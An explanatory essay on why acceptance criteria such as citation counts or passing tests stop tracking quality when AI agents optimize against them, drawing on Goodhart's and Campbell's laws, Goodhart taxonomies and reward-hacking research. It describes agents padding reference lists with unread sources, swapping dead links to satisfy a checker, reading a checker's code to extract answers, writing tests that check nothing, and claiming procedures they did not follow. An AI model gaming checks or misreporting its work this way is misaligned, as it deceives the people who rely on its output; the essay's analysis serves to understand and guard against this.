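# Why acceptance criteria that track quality in human work fail on work optimized by AI agents

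## What is an acceptance criterion, and why did it track quality in people's work?

An acceptance criterion is a checkable condition that delegated work must meet before the person who asked for it accepts it. A software customer may require a program to pass a set of tests, and a charity that pays for a research report may require a minimum number of sources. Such conditions save the customer from having to judge the whole work, and they were often a good enough guide to quality when people did the work. Customers now give AI systems the same kinds of work with the same conditions, and some of the results meet every condition but are still poor.

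### Terms

A deliverable is the finished work handed over, such as a code change, report, paper or letter. The word comes from project management. The Project Management Institute's *PMI Lexicon of Project Management Terms* (2024) defines acceptance criteria as conditions that must be met before a customer accepts a deliverable. NASA's *SWE-034*, the acceptance criteria page of its software engineering handbook, requires project managers to write the criteria down and advises developers to agree on them with the customer in advance.

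NASA's examples of acceptance criteria include accuracy, speed, throughput and reliability, as well as whether the technical data package is complete, whether the licences have been transferred, and whether documentation is available. The customer wants throughput for its own sake, and a test can measure it more or less directly. But the customer wants documentation so that operators can run the software, and having a manual only makes that more likely. A measurable feature used in place of the quality someone cares about is called a proxy, and many acceptance criteria are proxies.

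Here, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and often checking its own work against the stated criteria. An agent writing a report might search the web, open pages, draft the text, run a link checker, count its citations and revise until the count is right.

The calibration population is the past work, usually by people, in which someone saw a criterion go together with quality. Hardly anyone assembles it on purpose. For a manager, it may be the few dozen reports she has read over her career, which gave her the sense that the well-sourced ones were usually the good ones. A false pass is a deliverable that meets the criterion but is not good enough to accept.

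### A commissioned report

Suppose a housing charity pays for a report on damp in rented flats. The contract requires the report to cite at least 30 sources, contain five named sections (summary, background, evidence, options, and recommendations), and have no broken links. The charity's director can check all three conditions in 15 minutes without knowing anything about damp. She wants a report with true claims, evidence relevant to her tenants' flats, and recommendations she can act on, but checking for these would take days and expertise she lacks.

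Why should 30 sources and five headings raise her confidence in the rest? The explanation below is an argument from how people work, with some support from cases, but it is not a measured result. Its parts do not apply equally to all three conditions.

One reason citation counts tracked quality in consultants' reports is that both depended on the consultant's skill and effort. A consultant who knows the field and spends three weeks on a report will read a good deal, which produces more citations and makes the claims more accurate. One who skimps on the reading ends up with fewer sources and worse claims. The citations themselves do not make the report good, and adding ten more to a bad one would not improve it.

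Suppose a report's quality is *Q* = *s* + *u*, and a visible feature, such as its number of sources on some suitable scale, is *F* = *s* + *v*. Here *s* is the skill and effort that go into the report, and *u* and *v* are chance variations unrelated to *s* or to each other. The correlation between *F* and *Q* is then the variance of *s* divided by the square root of (var *s* + var *u*)(var *s* + var *v*). If *u* and *v* each have half the variance of *s*, the correlation is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, which is high enough that many people would rely on it. But *F* has no effect on *Q* in this model, so adding sources without putting more skill or effort into the report raises *F* and leaves its quality unchanged.

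People could always try that, but the effort mostly stopped them. To fake 30 sources, a consultant has to find 30 real publications on damp, get the authors and dates right, and put each one beside a sentence it could plausibly support. To do that convincingly he has to look inside most of them, and by then he has done much of the research. The work he still avoids is small compared with the damage to his reputation if the director opens a few of the sources and finds that they are about something else. This holds only where someone might check. If the director will only count the sources, copying the reference list from an older report is easy for a person too.

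Professional habit also ensured much of the quality that the contract left unspecified. The contract does not require that the sources support the sentences they accompany or that the recommendations follow from the evidence section, and it doesn't forbid citing a withdrawn paper. Nobody thought to write these rules down, because a competent consultant would follow them anyway. When the director trusted the three written conditions, she was also trusting perhaps a hundred unwritten ones. Formal acceptance procedures also rarely relied on the checklist alone. NASA wants the schedule to include adequate time for the customer to review the product, and the customer can negotiate over whatever falls short.

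Human work also stays within a familiar range. Consultants' reports on damp take weeks and might cite 15 to 80 sources. Careless ones tend to look careless, with inconsistent headings and half-finished references. Nobody hands in, the next morning, a perfectly formatted report that cites 400 sources and makes no sense. Whoever set the minimum at 30 sources based it on the usual reports, having seen no other kind.

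### A correlation in one population

A criterion of this kind therefore correlates with quality rather than defining it, and the correlation is known to hold only in the population where people observed it.

How often a passing report is sound depends partly on who writes the reports. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the charity has commissioned 100 reports, of which 70 were sound, and that 90% of the sound reports and 20% of the unsound ones met all three conditions. Then 63 sound reports and 6 unsound ones passed, so about 91% of the passing reports were sound. If a weaker pool of authors worked under the same contract and produced only 30 sound reports in 100, with the same pass rates, 27 sound and 14 unsound reports would pass, and only about 66% of the passing reports would be sound.

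The 20% matters even more. It reflects who wrote the unsound reports and how hard they found it to comply. If complying were so easy that every unsound report passed, the original pool would yield 63 sound passes and 30 unsound ones. Only 68% of the accepted reports would be sound, slightly worse than the 70% the director would get by accepting everything unread.

In the early 1970s, people working on British monetary policy relied on a relationship that had held in one period and failed in the next. Economists at the Bank of England were estimating how much money people and firms would choose to hold, given incomes, prices and interest rates. One of these economists, L. D. D. Price, concluded in March 1972 that such equations could be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, then fitted equations of this kind to data from the end of 1963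 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. For M3, the broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing bank deposits, forecast growth was too low in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty if the equation still holds.

Hacche considered that the equations might have been wrong from the start, but thought a change in circumstances was the more likely explanation. In 1971 the Bank had lifted its ceilings on lending, and the big clearing banks had given up their agreement on interest rates. The clearing banks then began to compete for large deposits, so holding money became more attractive. When Hacche added the interest rate on certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for large deposits) to the equations, the behaviour of M3 became easier to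 explain.

The older data had shown no significant effect of the rate paid on deposits. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, gives the likely reason: the banks' cartel had kept relative interest rates fixed for decades, so nobody had seen what would happen when they changed. The director is in a similar position with her 30 sources. Her experience comes from reports by people who had read what they cited, so it can't show her how well the count indicates quality when writers haven't read their sources.

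The comparison is limited because nobody was manipulating M3 to satisfy an equation. The equation for M1, the narrow measure, also held up much better, with only two significant misses in ten, so a change of population does not break every relationship.

### Goodhart and Campbell

According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, Goodhart's law first appears in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", one of two papers by Charles Goodhart from the bank's July 1975 conference in Sydney. Goodhart was then an adviser at the Bank of England (per Central Banking's profile of him). The law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

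Goodhart's remark was about monetary policy. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country chose the monetary aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he writes that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets. Some of that might have happened anyway, because choosing the relationship with the best record means choosing partly on luck. He calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

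The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. It is much stronger than the original, which describes only a tendency. Later writers have distinguished several mechanisms that Strathern's sentence covers. In one of them, extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches cases unlike those where the measure's correlation with the goal held.

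In Goodhart's own gloss, people under a target adjust their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities that set the target also want to claim success, so they may ignore manipulation they notice. The popular version leaves out the authorities' motive. The housing charity's director is in the same position as the authorities. She has a budget to close and a board waiting, and a report that meets the contract lets her say the project is finished.

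The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes. He stated his law in a discussion of official statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011). The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he argued, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor.

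Campbell's first example was Chicago, where people in the region trusted the census and doubted the vote, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used census figures for political decisions.

Campbell came close to the common-cause explanation when he discussed schools. He wrote that achievement tests may be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". Once the score becomes the goal of teaching, the tests lose that value and the teaching suffers too. In an experiment in Texarkana, contractors taught disadvantaged children for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores, and they taught the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a better score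 on that one test, and that they had delivered it. They treated the criterion as the definition of success, which most observers found scandalous.

### Criteria that were weak for people too

Some criteria tracked quality poorly in human work long before AI, as Campbell's other cases show. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Campbell, drawing on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, describes officers who left complaints unrecorded, or put off recording them until they had solved the crime. He also describes burglars who got lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, many of which Skolnick believed they had not committed. At an employment office, staff conducted quick and useless interviews when the office counted the cases each of them handled. When it counted placements instead, they concentrated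 on the people easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

These failures fit the argument about effort. Leaving a complaint out of the book takes no effort, and neither does cutting an interview short. In each case a person could improve the number without doing the work, and had a strong reason to. However, Campbell calls his own evidence "predominantly anecdotal". It shows that such failures happened, but not how often an indicator stayed reliable under pressure.

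Banks also found an easy way to meet a requirement without serving its purpose. One way to restrain lending was to make banks keep a certain share of their assets in liquid form. Goodhart explains that commercial bills, a form of short-term company debt, counted as liquid. A bank could therefore increase its liquid assets by adjusting its interest rates so that customers borrowed through bills instead of overdrafts. Its share of liquid assets would rise while the lending continued.

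By the same test, the three conditions on the damp report were never equally good. The condition on broken links mostly checked tidiness, because a free program can find them in a minute and an author can replace a dead link without reading either page. Headings are easy to type, but a person who types "Evidence" has to put something under it, and a director who glances at the page will notice if it is padding. The source count was the best of the three, as long as the authors expected somebody to open a few of the sources.

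## Why does the link between criterion and quality break when an agent aims at the criterion?

The housing charity's three conditions worked because a consultant who met them had usually done the research. An agent can meet them without doing the research, by collecting 30 references from search results, fitting them to sentences it has already written, and correcting the headings and links as it goes. Goodhart's law describes this outcome, but several mechanisms can produce it, and they need different repairs.

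*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its model, a regulator can't observe her goal, *G*, so she relies on a metric, *M*, and permits any state of the world in which *M* reaches a threshold, *c*. The charity fits this model closely, with the director as the regulator, each possible report as a state, the number of sources as *M*, and 30 as *c*.

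### Noise, causes and adversaries

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. An imperfect metric equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who selects for a high metric also selects for a large error. In the previous section's model, the chance variations in source count and in quality each had half the variance of skill and effort. If everything in that model is normally distributed, a report that scores 3 points above average on sources will be, on average, only 2 points above average in quality. A director who picks the best-sourced of ten drafts will, on average, get lower quality than the source count suggests, but higher quality than if she had picked at random. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

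Someone who understands the error can sometimes remove most of it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives an example in which the goal *y* has variance 1 and the metric *x* is either *y* + 10 or *y* − 10, with even odds. If *y* averages 0, it is almost never more than 3 or 4 away from 0, so an *x* of 11.5 must mean that *y* is 1.5, and an *x* of −7.8 must mean that *y* is 2.2. Someone who knows about the error will choose the second case, although its score is far lower. The director could make a similar correction if she knew that one consultancy always lists each chapter of a book as a separate source.

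*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law at all. Height is an imperfect measure of basketball ability, but if seven-foot players are better on average than players of six foot three, selecting on height doesn't make it a worse measure. The objection is a good one for agents. In the previous section's example, people wrote all 69 of the reports that passed, and 6 were still unsound. Noise explains false passes of that kind, but not why they would become more common when an agent takes over.

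In causal Goodhart, someone raises the metric without advancing the goal, because the correlation between them didn't come from the metric affecting the goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. The simplest case is metric manipulation, in which someone sets the metric directly, as a teacher does by changing grades or an agent does by typing references into a list. A person can also intervene on something between the goal and the metric. If a consultant's research fills a reference database and a program builds the source list from it, importing somebody else's database lengthens the list without adding to the research.

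Manheim and Garrabrant also consider an intervention on a shared cause of the goal and the metric, such as a teacher training pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests will then correlate less, because the pupils differ less in a skill that affects both. Something similar could happen to the charity without any padding. If one agent writes all its reports, skill and effort probably vary much less from report to report than among consultants. In the earlier formula, the correlation falls towards zero as the variance of *s* shrinks, so the source count would be a poor guide to which of the agent's reports were good.

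Adversarial Goodhart involves a second actor with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant connect one version with Campbell's law. In that version, for example, a firm that sells damp-proof paint might offer to write reports for the charity, knowing that the charity prefers long reference lists. The firm could pad the lists in reports that recommend its paint and leave the others short, so that when the charity selects for sources, it also selects for the paint. In the other version, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a story, which they treat as doubtful, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

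### Extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant define extremal Goodhart as the case where a metric takes an extreme value under conditions that may differ greatly from the ordinary ones in which people observed its relationship with the goal. They divide it into two forms.

The first is model insufficiency. People have learned an approximation that works in the ordinary range, and selection moves beyond that range. The true relationship can be the same everywhere, but the approximation leaves part of it out. A typical case is a statistical model that omits the higher powers of a variable because they made little difference in the data.

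Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the usefulness of a report with *n* sources is 0.5*n* − 0.002*n*². Each source adds something, but it also leaves the writer less time to read the others. Consultants usually cite 15 to 80 sources, and a straight line between those two points on the curve stays within about 2 points of it. A director who has seen only reports in that range will reasonably conclude that more sources make a better report. Extending the line to 250 sources predicts a usefulness of about 80, but the formula gives 0.

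In the second form, a change of regime, people may know the ordinary relationship perfectly, but a different one holds elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with wind. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so readings near that limit go with more damage than the usual trend predicts. Wind speed also varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Their formula for a change of regime is *G* = *M* + *x* when *M* is at most *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* when *M* is greater than *a*. For damp reports, *a* might be the largest number of sources anyone could read in the time available. Longer lists come from copying rather than reading, so *y* may be far below *x*.

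These two forms differ in how much the director could learn from old reports. With enough of them, she might notice that each extra source adds a little less than the one before, although Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a limited range makes the exact relationship hard to detect. But she could not learn *y* from any number of consultants' reports, because none of them comes from the region where *y* applies.

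Demski and Garrabrant relate the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation (estimating a value between points already observed) and extrapolation (estimating one beyond them). Regressional errors occur among familiar cases, so past reports show how large they tend to be. Extremal errors occur where there are no past reports, and they come with little warning because weak optimization may show nothing wrong. If the director tries out an agent by asking for 35 sources and likes the result, she has learned very little about what she would get by asking for 300.

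In principle, a probability distribution that gave enough weight to unfamiliar cases would solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone can rely on such a distribution when the proposals have been heavily optimized to score well under it. They think human judgement would fail under the same conditions, in which case a director could not count on spotting a poor report by its feel.

The definition is hard to apply to the charity's contract, because a minimum of 30 sources doesn't push anyone to an extreme. An agent can hand in 32, an ordinary number. But no consultant would have handed in 32 correctly formatted references, each beside a sentence it could plausibly support, without opening any of them. Demski and Garrabrant use a broader wording, in which optimization leaves the range where the correlation exists. This covers unfamiliar combinations like that one as well as unfamiliar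 values, so it is more useful for contracts that set a minimum.

Essay-grading software is an older example of such a combination. According to *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020), at least 22 US states used software that relied mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and subject-verb agreement. Randomly generated gibberish scored well if it contained plenty of sophisticated words. Pupils who write long, grammatical sentences with rare words are usually trying to say something, so pupils' essays would hardly have shown that the software needed to check for meaning.

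### Which mechanism fits an agent's report?

The causal explanation covers the most ordinary failure, in which the agent cites as many sources as a consultant would without doing the reading. This failure doesn't require anything extreme, or an agent that looks for weaknesses in the contract. Thomas and Uminsky mention what may be a human version, in which essay-grading software gave essays by students from mainland China higher marks than expert graders did, possibly because the students had memorized passages of good prose.

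An experiment with a legal reasoning model also fits the causal explanation. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained the model on a proxy reward for surface features such as citations, legal jargon and length. Over roughly 15,000 reward calls, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The correlation between gains in the two rewards stayed around zero and was often negative, which the researchers interpreted as decoupling rather than reversal. If the failure were purely extremal, one would expect the two rewards to rise together for a while before diverging, but the true reward never rose with the proxy. However, the training rewarded these features directly, which puts more pressure on a model than a contract puts on an agent that has already finished its training.

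The causal and extremal explanations are compatible. The causal one describes how the agent got its references, and the extremal one describes why the director's experience left her falsely confident about the result. Demski and Garrabrant find the same overlap in the case of an imagined AI system that takes control of the button its makers press to reward it. They could call this extremal, because the highest-scoring actions interfere with the button and ordinary ones don't, or causal, because the system's intervention breaks the link between the button and good behaviour. They leave open whether it belongs to one of the four types or to a fifth.

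In the adversarial explanation, the agent has to find a gap in the check itself. Suppose the charity gives the agent a program that looks for broken links but accepts any address that loads. An agent that keeps revising until the program reports no errors may replace every dead link with the publisher's home page, without any hostility towards the charity. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any sufficiently rich space of options will contain some that implement adversarial strategies, so a strong enough search can find them. A more blatant example is an agent that reads the source code of the program checking its work and extracts the expected answers, which Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) classify as adversarial in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*.

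By Manheim and Garrabrant's rules, all of these cases might count as adversarial, because the charity has given a second actor an incentive. If that actor raises the metric through a cause the regulator hadn't considered, they call it a normal cobra effect, which they also class as a form of causal Goodhart. If the incentive leads the actor to select so hard that regressional or extremal problems appear, they call it a non-causal cobra effect. In a reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim argues that every failure with several actors is a single-actor failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, calling a failure "adversarial" identifies who caused it but not how.

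The causal mechanism is therefore probably the main one for a contract like the charity's, and it leads to a report to which the director's experience doesn't apply. Gaps in the check matter more when the agent can run the check repeatedly or read its code, as coding agents often can.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The director, unhappy with the reports she is getting, might raise the minimum from 30 sources to 60. If the only problem is noise, the reports that pass will be better on average, though fewer may pass. If the agent is adding references without reading them, she'll get the same reports with longer reference lists. If reports go wrong when they leave the familiar range, the new minimum may make them worse by pushing more of them out of it. And if the agent has found that the contract counts every chapter of a book as a source, it can meet the new minimum by listing more chapters.

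A better test would be to commission 40 reports from the same agent, mention the minimum number of sources in only half of the requests, and have an expert grade all 40 without knowing which requests included it. If the source count correlates with the expert's grades only in the reports written without the minimum, aiming at the criterion broke the link. If it correlates with the grades in neither half, the agent's reports are a different population from the consultants' reports, and dropping the minimum won't restore the link.

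*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, names these two results. In a transfer failure, someone's understanding was right when they acquired it but has since gone out of date. In a non-interference failure, their understanding would still be right if their own intervention hadn't upset it. In a third type, a learning failure, the understanding was wrong from the start. The post also separates mistakes about which things cause which, the shape of a relationship, and the size and pattern of chance variation. This typology focuses on the director's beliefs and which of them she needs to change. For instance, if she thought that citing more sources made a report better, she was wrong about the causes even when consultants did the work.

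The agent's records can help to identify an extremal failure. They usually show which pages the agent opened, so the director can compare reports whose writer read most of the sources with reports whose writer read hardly any. If the count still tracks quality in the first group but not in the second, the criterion has a limited range, and reports whose writer read few of the sources fall outside it. To look for a gap in the check, the director can use a held-out check, a second test of the same requirements that the agent never sees while working. The charity might run a second link program that also compares the title of each page with the reference. If reports that passed the first program often fail the second, the agent has probably fitted its work to the first.

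The remedy depends on the diagnosis. If the problem is noise, the director can expect less from high scores and look for a metric that tracks quality more closely. If the agent has bypassed the reading, she has to check what the reading used to ensure, such as whether a source supports the sentence beside it, because a stricter version of the old count won't check that.

For extremal failures, Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization, which means choosing at random from the top fraction *f* of a trusted set of options instead of taking the best one. If the average error in the trusted set is at most *c*, the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*. With an average error of 2 points and a random choice from the top 10%, the director would overestimate quality by at most 20 points on average. The method requires a trusted set, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where one would come from. The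 charity's old reports might qualify, but that would not show how large the errors in an agent's reports are.

Gaps in the check may be the hardest problem to deal with. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a Goodhart regime from a Campbell regime. In the Goodhart regime, the evaluation stays fixed and the agent shifts effort from parts of the work that aren't evaluated to parts that are, so evaluating more parts improves the work. In the Campbell regime, the agent also makes its output harder to evaluate accurately. For example, an agent writing a damp report might bury weak evidence in a 200-page appendix. Improving the checks may then be self-defeating, because a more capable agent could degrade them faster than people improve them. The paper presents this as a conjecture.

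### Different uses of the same labels

Recent papers often borrow Manheim and Garrabrant's terms but don't always mean the same things by them. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the four types to review failures in the evaluation and safety of language models, without claiming that the failures share a single settled cause. The differences in meaning matter in papers that assign particular failures to particular types.

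Belenky and colleagues, who cite Manheim and Garrabrant for the taxonomy, define regressional failure as a correlation that holds on the training distribution and degrades under optimization pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant would describe much of that as extremal, since their regressional type requires only noise. Belenky and colleagues reserve "extremal" for cases where further optimization past a threshold makes the outcome worse. But this defines the type by its result instead of its cause. A metric can stop working under unfamiliar conditions without harming the goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that extreme causal interventions can be counterproductive too.

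Their examples show how easily the labels overlap. They use the extremal label for an agent that maximizes test coverage (the share of a program's code that its tests run) by writing tests that run the code but check nothing. They use the causal label for a language model that writes passing unit tests (small tests of individual parts of a program) without the development effort that used to make tests a sign of correct code. One could defend either label for either case, because both agents produced tests without the care that normally goes into them.

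*The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then don't. It uses "regressional" for a correlation that breaks at the optimum, but the main problem it describes seems closer to the causal type. A system can write that it will read each file individually, then either do that or load all the files in one batch. The text is identical in both cases, and nine human raters who saw only the text couldn't reliably tell which had happened. Similarly, a director who reads in a report on damp that its writer "reviewed 32 studies" can't reliably tell from the text whether the writer did.

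## How much optimization turns a useful criterion into a harmful one?

Mild optimization is often harmless and may help. If an agent writes three drafts of the damp report and submits the one with the most sources, the housing charity will probably get a better report than if the agent had submitted its first draft. If the agent chooses from 3,000 drafts in the same way, the charity will probably get the one with the most padding. Optimization pressure is how hard a process searches or trains for a high score on the proxy. For an agent that chooses among its own drafts, a simple measure is the number of drafts.

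### An example with three drafts

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example, small enough to work by hand, of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a language model to produce outputs that score well on a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer.

The system in the example can produce three outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their quality, the chance that each is acceptable, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. For the charity, they might be a sound report, a thin one, and a padded one that lists many sources nobody has read. The proxy is 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which is 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 for the three reports. The sound report therefore gets a proxy score of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, the thin one 0.48 and the padded one 0.64.

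If the system submits the first report it produces, the average quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. At this stage the proxy correlates strongly with quality (about 0.88) because it correctly ranks the sound and thin reports, which make up 98% of the output.

Training in Gans's model multiplies the probability of each output by exp(*r*/λ), where *r* is its proxy score, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A smaller λ means harder training. As λ approaches 0, the system produces only the padded report and quality falls to 0.4. Gans shows that quality must drop below 0.743 along the way but does not calculate how it changes with λ. A calculation from his numbers shows that quality first rises to about 0.86, near λ = 0.035, and falls below 0.743 at about λ = 0.008.

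The paper does not work out what happens when an agent writes *n* drafts and hands in the one with the highest score, but this too needs only arithmetic on the same numbers. The padded draft has the highest score, so the agent hands it in whenever at least one of the *n* drafts is padded, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It hands in a thin draft only if all *n* are thin, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. In the remaining cases, with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ, it hands in a sound one. The expected quality is therefore

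0.9(0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6 × 0.49ⁿ + 0.4(1 − 0.98ⁿ) = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

With four drafts, 0.98⁴ is 0.922 and 0.49⁴ is 0.058, which gives 0.4 + 0.461 − 0.017 = 0.844.

| Drafts | Chance of handing in the padded one | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
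| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Quality peaks at four drafts because most of the benefit of extra drafts comes early, while the risk of a padded one keeps growing. Each extra draft roughly halves the chance that the agent has only thin drafts to choose from, but it also raises the chance that at least one is padded, by about two percentage points per draft at first. From 19 drafts on, the charity would do better to take the first one unread. Between 4 and 100 drafts, the score keeps rising, by 0.024 in total, while quality falls by 0.378.

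The turning point depends on how rare the padded draft is. If it turned up once in 1,000 drafts instead of once in 50, and the other two were equally likely, quality would peak at 9 drafts and would not fall below its starting level until 358. A director who had read 20 of the agent's ordinary reports would probably have seen no padded one in either case, so she would have no good way to tell the two cases apart.

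### Tails of the discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the problem more generally by writing the measure as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. In Gans's example, the discrepancies are −0.28 for the sound report, −0.12 for the thin one and +0.24 for the padded one. If ξ is independent of *G* and its variance is ε² times that of *G*, the correlation between *M* and *G* is 1/√(1 + ε²). When ε is small, *M* is therefore a reliable measure of *G* as long as nobody selects on *M*.

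El-Mhamdi and Hoang model optimization by keeping only the top share α of candidates by *M* and letting α shrink. Picking the best-scoring of *n* drafts is much like keeping the top 1/*n*. They then ask whether *M* and *G* are still correlated among the remaining candidates, and how good those candidates are on average.

The answer depends mostly on the tails of the distributions of *G* and ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Human height has light tails, so nobody is three times as tall as the average. Wealth has heavy tails, so some people have thousands of times the average. A candidate with an extremely high *M* must have an extreme *G*, an extreme ξ or both. If ξ has the heavier tail, an extreme ξ is the more likely cause, and selecting harder mostly finds larger errors.

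Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, name the possible outcomes. In the benign regime, the correlation among the survivors fades to zero but their quality keeps rising towards its maximum. This happens when *G* and ξ are both normally distributed, as in the first section's model of the charity's reports. In that model, the correlation between source count and quality is 0.67 among all reports, about 0.35 among the best-sourced tenth, and about 0.27 among the best-sourced hundredth. Yet the average quality of the best-sourced tenth is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and that of the best-sourced hundredth is 1.8 above. Source count becomes a poor guide to which of the top reports is best, but selecting by it still raises average quality.

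In the weak regime, quality levels off below its maximum however hard anyone optimizes. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula, average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9 by the time the director keeps only the top tenth, and stricter selection doesn't raise it further.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the strong regime, the harmful one, when quality is again spread between 0 and 1 but the discrepancy follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks only as a power of *x*. As the director becomes more selective, average quality first rises and then drops sharply, and the correlation between score and quality among those selected turns negative.

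When discrepancies follow a power law, the average of all those above a given value is a fixed multiple of that value. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, the multiple is 1.67. Suppose a report needs a score of 10 to pass. A perfect report, with quality 1, needs a discrepancy of at least 9, and the perfect reports that pass have an average discrepancy of 15 and an average score of 16. A worthless report, with quality 0, needs a discrepancy of at least 10, and the worthless reports that pass have an average discrepancy of 16.7, which is also their average score. Among reports that pass, the worthless ones therefore score higher on average than the perfect ones. If the director raises the passing score to 1,000, perfect and worthless reports need almost the same discrepancy and pass almost equally often, so the average quality of passing reports returns to about 0.5, as if she had picked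 at random.

When the discrepancy follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation before selection. If ρ is 0.9, the director shouldn't keep fewer than about half of the reports, and if it is 0.99, no fewer than 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These limits depend on the power-law assumption. If quality also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When quality has the heavier tail, the correlation approaches 1 as selection gets stricter. In an example where the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the harm begins only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million.

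The two papers define "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it when the correlation among survivors becomes negative, while Majka and El-Mhamdi use it only when quality falls to its minimum. A case where quality rises and then returns to 0.5 is strong by the earlier definition and weak by the later one.

### When the discrepancy depends on quality

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. If *G* and ξ are jointly normal and *G* has the larger variance, the regime stays benign, and among candidates with a score above a high threshold *m*, the average goal is about

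*m* × (var *G* + cov) / (var *G* + var ξ + 2 cov),

where cov is the covariance between *G* and ξ. The charity's model is a case of this. The discrepancy there is the count's chance variation minus quality's, so it has a negative covariance with quality. Put in the first section's variances, and the fraction comes to 2/3, which is why a report 3 points above average on sources was only 2 points above average in quality.

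Selection can do much more harm when errors are heavy-tailed and also depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the measure's error has an average of zero and the same small variance at every level of quality, but has heavier tails where quality is lower. Strict enough selection then makes average quality fall without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example also gives the worst candidates the largest errors. Average quality is 1 before selection and falls towards 0, its minimum, roughly as 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *m* is the threshold (in units of the smallest possible error) and a larger *b* means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 10, average quality is about 0.01 for *b* = 3 and 0.001 for *b* = 4. The lighter tail lowers quality more here, so comparing tails is not enough to predict the harm when the error depends on quality.

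The charity's source count may well be a bad case. A report on damp can only be so good, but an agent can lengthen its reference list almost without limit, and an agent that has read least has the most reason to. Consultants who had to find each publication themselves probably produced discrepancies with much lighter tails. This is a guess based on how the work is done, since nobody has measured either distribution.

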